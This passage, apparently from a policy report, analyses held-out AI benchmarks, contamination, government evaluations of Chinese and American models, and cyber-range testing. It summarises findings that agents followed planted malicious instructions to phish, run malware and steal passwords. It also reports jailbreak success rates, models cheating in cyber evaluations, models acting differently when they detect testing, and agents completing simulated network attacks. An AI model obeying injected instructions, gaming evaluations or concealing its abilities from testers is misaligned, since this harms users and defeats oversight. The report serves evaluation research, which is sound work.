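| Judge from an image whether a tiny electronic device contains no, one or two "quantum dots" | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
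| Check whether software has correctly identified all the listed variants in a region of a genome | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of false alarms and misses | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

On the genome task, the model did slightly worse than a coin toss, which would have an average error rate of 0.5. With 10,000 trials, the difference is unlikely to be bad luck. On the video task, the figure of 0.069 alone doesn't show how uncertain the result is. Even with 3,000 trials, the top of the interval is more than three times the bottom. One likely reason is that the measure depends heavily on a small number of heavily penalized mistakes.

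NIST's *AITE Overview* says that the results of every submitted system will appear online with the submitting organisation's name. This would make it much harder to copy what Meta did on Chatbot Arena, since the results of all 27 versions would be public. The road map does not mention a cap on submissions, only a queue in which NIST tests models in order of arrival. A company could therefore still learn from repeated attempts, though everyone could see how many it had made.

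NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases. In the first, it will accept a very small number of additional tests and models to practise working with outsiders. In the second, it will add more kinds of task and more ways to score them, and in the third it will take on large numbers of tests and models. In the fourth, it will keep expanding the programme and adjust it to new needs. NIST eventually aims to have a fully automated system with hundreds of tests, secure enough for sensitive government data. It has given no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many people want to take part.

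The programme is still too small to support many conclusions about models in general. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks.

### From writing a question to retiring it

A held-out test needs questions that have never been public. If an expert adapts a question from a textbook, a model may already have been trained on the answer. Drafting a question with a commercial chatbot sends the text to a developer's servers. Writers therefore need to search for close matches to their questions and work offline where they can. A second expert should also solve each question without seeing the answer key.

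The next job is to control who can read the questions. NIST treats the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that isn't classified. The test's custodian can also limit copies of the file, log each time someone opens it, and put a unique random string in it. If a model later reproduces that string, the custodian knows the file has leaked.

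Running the model is the hardest step to do safely. Most commercial models run only on their developers' servers, so a tester who uses the normal paid service sends the company every question. The company does not receive the answers, but it could hire experts to write them. Testers have three main options:

- They can run the model on their own machines, which keeps the questions in their hands but requires the developer to part with its most valuable asset. For an open-weight model this is easy.
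- They can use the developer's servers under a contract that forbids the company to store or read the questions. This is cheap, but outsiders can rarely check that the company complied.
- They can put the model and the questions on a sealed system that neither side can inspect alone. This protects both, but it is harder to build, and both sides have to trust the seal.

In March, NIST (2026) described a research collaboration on evaluations that meet the requirements of both AI developers and data owners and are still rigorous enough for researchers.

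The tester then has to decide how much to reveal. A developer needs to know about a dangerous weakness, but rarely which of 285 questions its model got wrong. The safest policy is to agree on the number of submissions beforehand, report an overall score with its uncertainty interval, and count every version the developer tests.

Questions also become less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer give evaluators much information. They used item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

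In this version, the information from one question is a²p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of getting it right. This is highest when p is 50%, and a question the model gets right 98% of the time provides only about 8% as much. A test full of such questions can therefore hardly separate good models from excellent ones. Ellison and colleagues found that a set of harder tasks could still tell models apart, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

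A custodian should replace questions that have become too easy, may have leaked, or have gone to too many companies' servers. To keep scores comparable over time, it can give the old and new sets to the same models and measure the difference in difficulty. If the old questions are harmless, it can then publish them so that outsiders can check the earlier results.

### Who holds the questions

Some test owners accept limited exposure. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, has a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models. It does not publish these puzzles, but companies' servers receive them during a test. The foundation keeps a separate private set for a competition in which systems run offline. A high score on the semi-private set is therefore better evidence than one on a public set, but its value still depends partly on the companies' honesty.

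OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very difficult mathematics problems commissioned by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Epoch later began to hold back the solutions to 50 problems.

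The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and possibly a different selection of problems, so the gap does not show that OpenAI trained on the test. But outsiders could not rule that out because OpenAI had seen the problems, a doubt Epoch could have prevented by keeping all the solutions to itself.

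According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, the test from Scale AI and the US centre. The centre and other government experts advised on what the test should cover and how to classify the questions. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and Scale ran the test.

Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reported that they scored about 32% on dual-use tasks by themselves and about 48% with a model's help, an uplift of roughly 16 percentage points for people who already knew some chemistry. The models alone averaged about 50%, so the participants may have added little of their own, if the tasks were comparable.

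Sehwag also had the models rate how serious the dual-use risk was in each scenario, and their ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts. A benchmark that scored only whether answers were correct would not have shown this disagreement.

Scale wants the government to commission more tests of this kind. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposed that agencies choose the risks and interpret the results, while outside evaluators build and run the tests. This would spare the US centre some expensive work, but Scale sells this service and has long had AI developers as customers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company. These ties don't suggest that anyone has misused DualChem's questions, but they do mean that the government should know who at Scale can read them, and should probably keep some questions that Scale has never seen.

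### Errors that outsiders cannot find

Public benchmarks contain many mistakes, and people find them because anyone can read the questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% had errors, such as a wrong answer key or two correct options. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Virology is one of the subjects governments worry about most, and a held-out virology test with that many errors could mislead officials for years because outsiders couldn't check its questions.

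Errors in the answer key are especially harmful at high scores. If 6% of the keyed answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 94%, and a model that scores 97% has probably been exposed to the key. A custodian can look for wrongly keyed questions by checking where the strongest models give the same answer but the key differs. It can also pay independent experts to review a random sample. If they check 100 of 600 questions and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

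Many secret tests have a few hundred questions at most, because experts' time is expensive and questions about weapons need reviewers whom the government trusts. Scores from such small tests have wide confidence intervals. Adding public questions narrows the interval but brings back contamination, so publishing the wide interval is usually better.

Held-out tests still depend on the custodian's honesty. A dishonest custodian could leak questions to a favoured company, drop those that a rival answered well, or invent a score, and nobody outside could repeat the test. Using two custodians with separate sets offers some protection, since a company that had seen one set would do suspiciously better on it than on the other. Researchers may eventually reduce the need for custodians. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes that benchmark owners publish their questions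 in a form that models can answer but cannot learn from in training. If that worked, anyone could run the test without keeping it secret.

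## Can a state fairly test a rival's models?

A government that keeps its test questions secret could rig the test, and it has a motive to do so when the model comes from a rival country. The US centre, then called CAISI, published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, while it also had the job of promoting American AI abroad. The 2026 report is much more careful than the publicity for the 2025 one, and it gives enough detail for outsiders to check much of its reasoning.

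### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out: ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new version works. CAISI also built another of the nine, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges in which the model has to break into a program to find a hidden string.

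| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
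| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| All five | Overall score, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

On the other two mathematics contests, all four models scored between 92% and 99%. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

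According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own benchmark results made the model look only about two months behind. But DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 trailed the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). CAISI's report doesn't mention this concession, which makes the disagreement look bigger than it was.

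CAISI also charted DeepSeek's results on the benchmarks in its paper alongside its results on benchmarks the company had left out. DeepSeek did much worse on the second group. That would probably be true of most developers. To find out whether DeepSeek was unusually selective, CAISI could have divided OpenAI's and Anthropic's results in the same way.

### One score from nine tests

CAISI combined the results with the simplest version of item response theory, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model:

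p = σ(θ − δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the successes and failures. CAISI's data covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, more than the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek comparison.

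CAISI then put the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, so its odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1 and it solves the task about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61% of the time. CAISI's page rounds the scale from 3.16 to threefold for every 200 points, which would make GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high.

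The 14-fold odds apply to a single task, while a benchmark averages easy tasks with hard ones, so the gaps in the table look smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, 79% against 46% is an odds ratio of only about 4. Suppose DeepSeek's chances on three tasks are 5%, 50% and 95%, an average of 50%. Multiplying the odds on each by 14 gives GPT-5.5 chances of about 43%, 93% and nearly 100%. Its average is 79%, which looks like a much smaller lead than 14 times the odds.

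The overall score also depends on the weights. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain. If only the nine benchmarks counted, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 would each get a fifth, because each is alone in its domain. PortBench would get a tenth, and each mathematics contest a fifteenth. Half the total weight would therefore go to the three tests where DeepSeek was furthest behind GPT-5.5. Equal weighting is a reasonable rule, but someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics could use the same results to argue that the models were close.

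DeepSeek's cyber score is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest.

### Is one kind of ability enough?

The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong AI models from weak ones equally sharply. Two models that get the same number of equally weighted questions right on the same test therefore receive the same ability score, which is an advantage in a politically sensitive comparison. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that more complicated versions can give two models with equal accuracy different scores depending on which questions they missed, because some questions count as more informative than others. A Chinese company whose model scored lower despite equal accuracy would have good reason to be suspicious.

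CAISI said it also chose the simple version because it predicts results well. Some outside evidence supports this. On its *Terminal-Bench* page, the Stanford AIMS Lab fits a Rasch model to more than 80,000 results on 89 command-line tasks, with a fifth of the results hidden. The fitted model gave a hidden success a higher probability than a hidden failure about 92% of the time.

The Rasch model can predict most results well and still be unfair to one AI model. It also assumes that a single ability explains performance in every domain, and CAISI's table gives reason to doubt that. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek overall, so under the Rasch model it should have about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. Yet DeepSeek did slightly better on all three mathematics contests. Each contest has only 30 to 58 problems, so luck could explain some of this. But DeepSeek may also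 be stronger at mathematics than at hacking, in which case a single score would not describe it well.

### From points to months

To turn the scores into a time lag, CAISI plotted the ability of each country's best models against their release dates and fitted a straight line to each country's frontier. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the time since the American line passed the level the Chinese line has now reached. DeepSeek V4's nearest American match was GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier, in August 2025.

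GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4. If GPT-5 is about level with DeepSeek V4, the American frontier rose by more than 50 points a month between the two GPT releases. At that rate, DeepSeek's 28-point margin of error equals only about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks could easily change the estimate of DeepSeek's lag by more than that.

CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), matched another Chinese model, released in June, with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. In cyber capability alone, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The change from eight months to six may partly reflect Chinese progress, but part of it could also have come from the tests, because the July results table no longer included abstract reasoning and CAISI had added ExploitBench to the cyber tests.

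CAISI said that it had committed to its benchmark suite before the DeepSeek evaluation and did not choose benchmarks by their results. This answers an important charge, but outsiders could have checked the claim only if CAISI had published the list, or a cryptographic hash of it, beforehand. Keeping the same core tests from one report to the next would also have made the trend easier to trust.

### The drop on PortBench

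DeepSeek scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, and 44% on the held-out PortBench. This gap is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the public test once the American models are also considered.

| Model | Country | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | US | 90% | 80% | 10 |
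| Opus 4.6 | US | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | US | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75% | 42% | 33 |

GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to DeepSeek in overall ability, dropped slightly more than DeepSeek. The difference means little, because DeepSeek's PortBench score alone has a standard error of 5.4 points. The odds of success fell by a factor of about 4 for GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.8 and both Chinese models, but only about 1.2 for GPT-5.5. Either all the models with large drops were contaminated, or PortBench requires something that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have and the others lack.

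The two benchmarks differ in many ways besides secrecy. SWE-Bench Verified asks a model to fix reported faults in existing Python projects, while PortBench asks it to rebuild a whole program in another language. CAISI also gave models twice as large a budget of weighted tokens on PortBench (tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write). The score of a model that was good at long projects would drop less on PortBench even if no questions had leaked.

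DeepSeek also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's July report describes as public. This suggests the kind of task matters. DeepSeek was close to the leading American models on written science questions and mathematics, but well behind on puzzles and long tasks that require an agent, whether or not the questions were secret.

To separate these explanations, a tester would need more than one public test and one private one:

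1. Write new repair tasks by SWE-Bench Verified's procedure, in the same language and from similar projects, and keep them secret.
2. Give the public and secret repair tasks to every model, including some finished before the public set came out.
3. Give the same models secret porting tasks that take skilled programmers about as long as the repairs, with the same budget and scoring rule.

Suppose a suspect model scores 74% on the public repairs, 64% on the secret repairs and 44% on the secret porting tasks. The older models score four points lower on the secret repairs than on the public ones, so the secret repairs are about four points harder. Contamination or tuning to the public test may explain the other six points of the suspect model's drop between the two sets. The further 20-point drop comes from the switch from repairs to porting. A careful analyst would make these comparisons in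 odds rather than percentage points, because a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale.

Testers can also look for bias one question at a time. A question shows "differential item functioning" if it is easier for one group than for another of equal overall ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied this idea to groups of models in an AI safety benchmark. If Chinese models did unusually well on a few dozen public questions given their overall ability, the questions might have leaked into their training data. If they did unusually badly, the wording or answer format might put them at a disadvantage.

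The difficulty is that there are few models to compare. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) describes the usual situation as few models and many questions, and its stress test used 50 models and 200 questions. CAISI had 35 models across both countries. CAISI could still release each model's result on each public question, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends for the whole field, so that other researchers can examine the results.

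### The 2025 evaluation

CAISI's first DeepSeek report was broader. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

In a simulated environment, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

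CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, though the underlying rates are less dramatic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that on one dataset DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

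Language made an even larger difference in CAISI's next evaluation. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Testing only in English would therefore have missed most of the agreement. CAISI had expanded the set of questions since September, so these rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

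Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the September results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's figures are more mixed. In its later table, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 37% on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, against 66% for GPT-5. But V3.1 was less than a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and it beat Opus 4 on both mathematics contests in the table, by 78% to 67% on one of them. Even when a government laboratory runs a fair test, a minister's description of the results can cost it some credibility.

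### What the critics said

Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, attacked CAISI's report as protectionism and objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that outsiders could not reproduce its private benchmarks. This second objection applies to only part of the work. Tom's Hardware listed many public tests in the report, including SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA, three mathematics contests and the AgentDojo tests of hijacking. But no standard test of censorship existed, so CAISI built a private one for the subject on which readers had most reason to fear bias.

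Hartford also complained that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. This is a good objection, because testing whether models agree with Beijing's talking points can show that DeepSeek's models favour them, but not whether American models favour Washington's. A fairly simple remedy would be to collect misleading official claims from both countries, ask the models about them in both languages, and have people from several other countries grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

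Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Hartford wrote that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. Hartford also accused the government of confusing the risks of the model itself with the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China, which people avoid by running the model at home. That distinction is correct and important for buyers, but it does not refute the hijacking and censorship findings, because a downloaded model has the same vulnerabilities and political bias. Hartford noted that the report contained no evidence of backdoors in the weights, though readers who had seen only the headlines might have assumed it did.

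CAISI's 2026 reports address several of these complaints, intentionally or not. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond score to rule out errors in its setup. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests; scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. It also published results that favoured Chinese models, including that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded.

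Reproducing one of DeepSeek's own agent results would have been a better check on the setup than using GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so a model can score normally on it even if something is wrong with the way it uses tools. Two of the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek lagged most were agent tests, and CAISI acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, another agent test, tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

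CAISI also accessed the two countries' models differently for the July report, running the Chinese ones on its own servers and the American ones through their developers' services. The PortBench questions therefore passed through American companies' computers but not Chinese companies'. Nobody has shown that a company kept or used the questions, but any such leak would favour the American companies.

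Safeguards raise a similar problem. In the July capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their filters switched off. In the security tests, it switched the filters on for the American models and added none to the Chinese ones. Both choices make sense, because the capability tests measure ability and the security tests measure what a typical user gets. But a hospital that put its own filter around GLM-5.2 might get better protection than CAISI's comparison suggests.

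### Which model is cheaper?

In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. Hartford described the claim as a comparison of cost per token and objected that it came with no methodology. CAISI actually compared the cost of reaching similar results, which is more useful to a buyer but depends heavily on which American model is chosen.

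In 2026 CAISI explained how it chose an American model to compare with DeepSeek V4 on cost. It removed models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks, then those that cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. This reversed the headline finding of the earlier report, which is some evidence that CAISI was not choosing its conclusions in advance.

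CAISI measured the total cost of each task because prices per token were not enough to determine which model was cheaper to use. DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million tokens of new input and $3.48 for a million tokens of output, while GPT-5.4 mini charged $0.75 and $4.50. If both models used the same number of tokens, DeepSeek would be cheaper on tasks with more output than new input, and GPT-5.4 mini on most of the others. But one model may produce three times as much output as the other to solve the same problem.

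The cost comparison counted only tasks that both models solved. This compares the models on the same tasks but leaves out money spent on failed attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $1 with either model, and one model succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%. Their costs would be equal on the tasks they both solve, but each success would cost an average of $1.25 with the first and $2.50 with the second. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 had similar success rates on most tests, so the omission probably matters less here than it would in a comparison with GPT-5.5.

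### Other estimates of the gap

Independent researchers mostly estimate that China is slightly less than eight months behind. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index with a method similar to CAISI's, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The UK institute estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reported. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months.

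The choice of index can matter more than which country does the testing. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated the gap between Chinese models and the US frontier after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The gap was about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index, where short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58% of the weight, and about five months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index.

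scaling01 also distinguishes between looking backward and looking forward. The backward gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and the forward gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. On Epoch's index, the trend for Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The two gaps differ whenever one side is improving faster than the other, so a minister who hears "five months" should ask which one it is.

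Other analysts give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%. Small percentages can hide large differences on tests that the best models have almost mastered. GPT-5.5 scored only six points higher than DeepSeek V4 on GPQA-Diamond, but DeepSeek made two and a half times as many mistakes.

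| Estimate | Period or model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in its own paper | V4, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| UK institute | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | about 1.5 or 5 months, depending on the index |
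| China Daily | October 2026 | around 3% |

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 is the highest in the table, but it is only a month above the UK institute's range and well inside Epoch's. If the American government had wanted to exaggerate its lead, it could have claimed a much larger one. The estimates leave out unreleased models. Both American and Chinese laboratories may have better models that they haven't released, so none of these figures measures the gap between what the two countries can build.

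By autumn the gap may have stopped shrinking. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months. Ahmed cited export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

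### Testing in the other direction

A Chinese institute would find it harder to test American models than CAISI found it to test DeepSeek V4, which CAISI could run on its own machines. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are closed, so a Chinese tester would have to use their developers' services, send its secret questions to American companies, and accept whatever filters the companies left on. Refusals would lower the scores, so the results would probably make American models look weaker than they are.

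The Chinese tester could at least run gpt-oss, which is open-weight, under the same conditions as a Chinese model. If American and Chinese institutes each tested the same few open-weight models from both countries, using their own secret questions, outsiders could compare the rankings without either institute showing the other its questions. A biased government would tend to rank its own country's models higher than the other government did. Agreement between the two rankings would be better evidence of fairness than either government's assurances.

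## Do test results predict what happens outside the test?

An American and a Chinese institute could agree on every model's score and still misjudge what those models would do to a real hospital's computers. If both tested on simulated companies with no security staff, for example, they would make the same mistake. Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, provide some of the best evidence on whether results hold outside the test, partly because their builders have explained how they differ from real networks.

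### Why a score can be too high

Many ranges have no defenders. Real companies run software that raises an alert when a program behaves oddly, and many employ people who then lock the intruder out. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack in 60% of its attempts on an undefended range. If each step carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice and end the attack, the model would get through all 32 steps unnoticed about 19% of the time (0.95³²), and its success rate would fall to about 12%. The real drop could be smaller, because defenders miss alerts and a model that expected resistance might move more carefully.

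Designers also tend to plant the weaknesses, which guarantees that a way through exists. A real network might have none that the attacker can find. The contractor Booz Allen allows for this in its Cyber Weapon Index, which rates how well models create and carry out cyberattacks. In its flaw-finding test, the firm plants flaws in a small section of code for the easy version, but the difficult version requires the model to find new flaws in a large section. Booz Allen scores models on records of what they did in a live environment, not on their own reports of success.

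Cheating inflates scores too. In July the UK institute, AISI, reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can usually spot cheating only by reading the record of a model's attempt, and AISI has since released a free tool, Transect, to help them.

### Elicitation

A score can also be too low because the tester didn't get the best out of the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm asked the models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work, then closed the gap. Anyone who had used the original ranking to decide which models were dangerous would have missed some that needed only better software.

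Careful elicitation starts with practice tasks. The tester tries different prompts, tools and ways of dividing up the work, and reads the failed attempts to see where the model got stuck. When further changes stop helping, the tester freezes the setup and runs it on tasks not used for tuning. Without fresh tasks, choosing the best of 20 prompts would inflate the score by luck, just as choosing the best of 27 models does. The tester should also put similar effort into every model, or the ranking will partly reflect differences in that effort. AISI published a protocol for such experiments in 2025.

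Even a good protocol can't prove that a model is unable to do better, because another team might later find a better prompt, and attackers can search for one for as long as they like.

Test results depend on the computing budget as much as on the prompt. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use in one attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the cap changes the measured ability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast frontier models seem to improve. If newer models make better use of long attempts than older ones, a low cap will understate their ability more, and progress will look slower than it is. AISI has released optstop, a tool that spends more of the budget on tasks where the result is still uncertain and stops early on the others.

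A model's refusals can also lower its score. The UK and US institutes test American models with the developers' filters switched off. The results show what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could get out of a model, but they overstate what an ordinary user could.

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, so neither a low score nor good behaviour is fully reassuring. In April AISI reported that an agent confined to its research platform had worked out which organisation was running it.

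A single test can have errors in both directions. A cyber range with no defenders makes attacks easier, but a small token budget limits how much the model can attempt. The result might overstate the danger, understate it or be about right by accident, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

### "The Last Ones"

The UK institute's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers record how far the model gets on average and how often it reaches the end.

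Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range's 32-step simulated attack, in April 2026. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten. In July, the US and UK institutes ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the range with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

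| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Full completions can rise suddenly because small chances of failure at each step compound over a long attack. If a model had a 93% chance of getting past each step, it would complete all 32 steps about 10% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish about 52% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the average number of steps completed would only roughly double, from about 12 to 23. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry, but testers should still record partial progress, because a model that never finishes may be only slightly less reliable at each step than one that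 finishes half the time.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access to the network. It also noted that "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, is easier to attack than a real one because it has no active defenders or defensive software, no penalty for setting off alerts, and a path deliberately built in for the attacker. The conclusion is reasonably modest, but it still depends on weakly defended real companies resembling the simulated one.

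### What one success in ten means

Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 44.5% (the exact 95% interval). Six successes in ten give an interval from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had seven successes between them, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The average steps, 17 against 28.5, are therefore better evidence than the success counts that the leading American models were ahead.

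The confidence interval for no successes in 41 tasks runs from 0% to 8.6%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would score zero about 12% of the time. If an attacker with that model could make 50 independent attempts on similar flaws, the chance of at least one success would be about 92%. The result shows that Kimi K3 was well behind models that succeeded on half the tasks, but it doesn't rule out that Kimi K3 could sometimes succeed.

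More attempts would narrow these intervals, but only for the same tasks. Running "The Last Ones" a thousand times would measure a model's success rate on that network very precisely, but testers would still have sampled only one network. To estimate how a model would do against companies in general, they would need many test networks that differ in the ways companies do. They would probably learn more from ten attempts on each of ten networks than from a hundred on one.

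### Zero Energy

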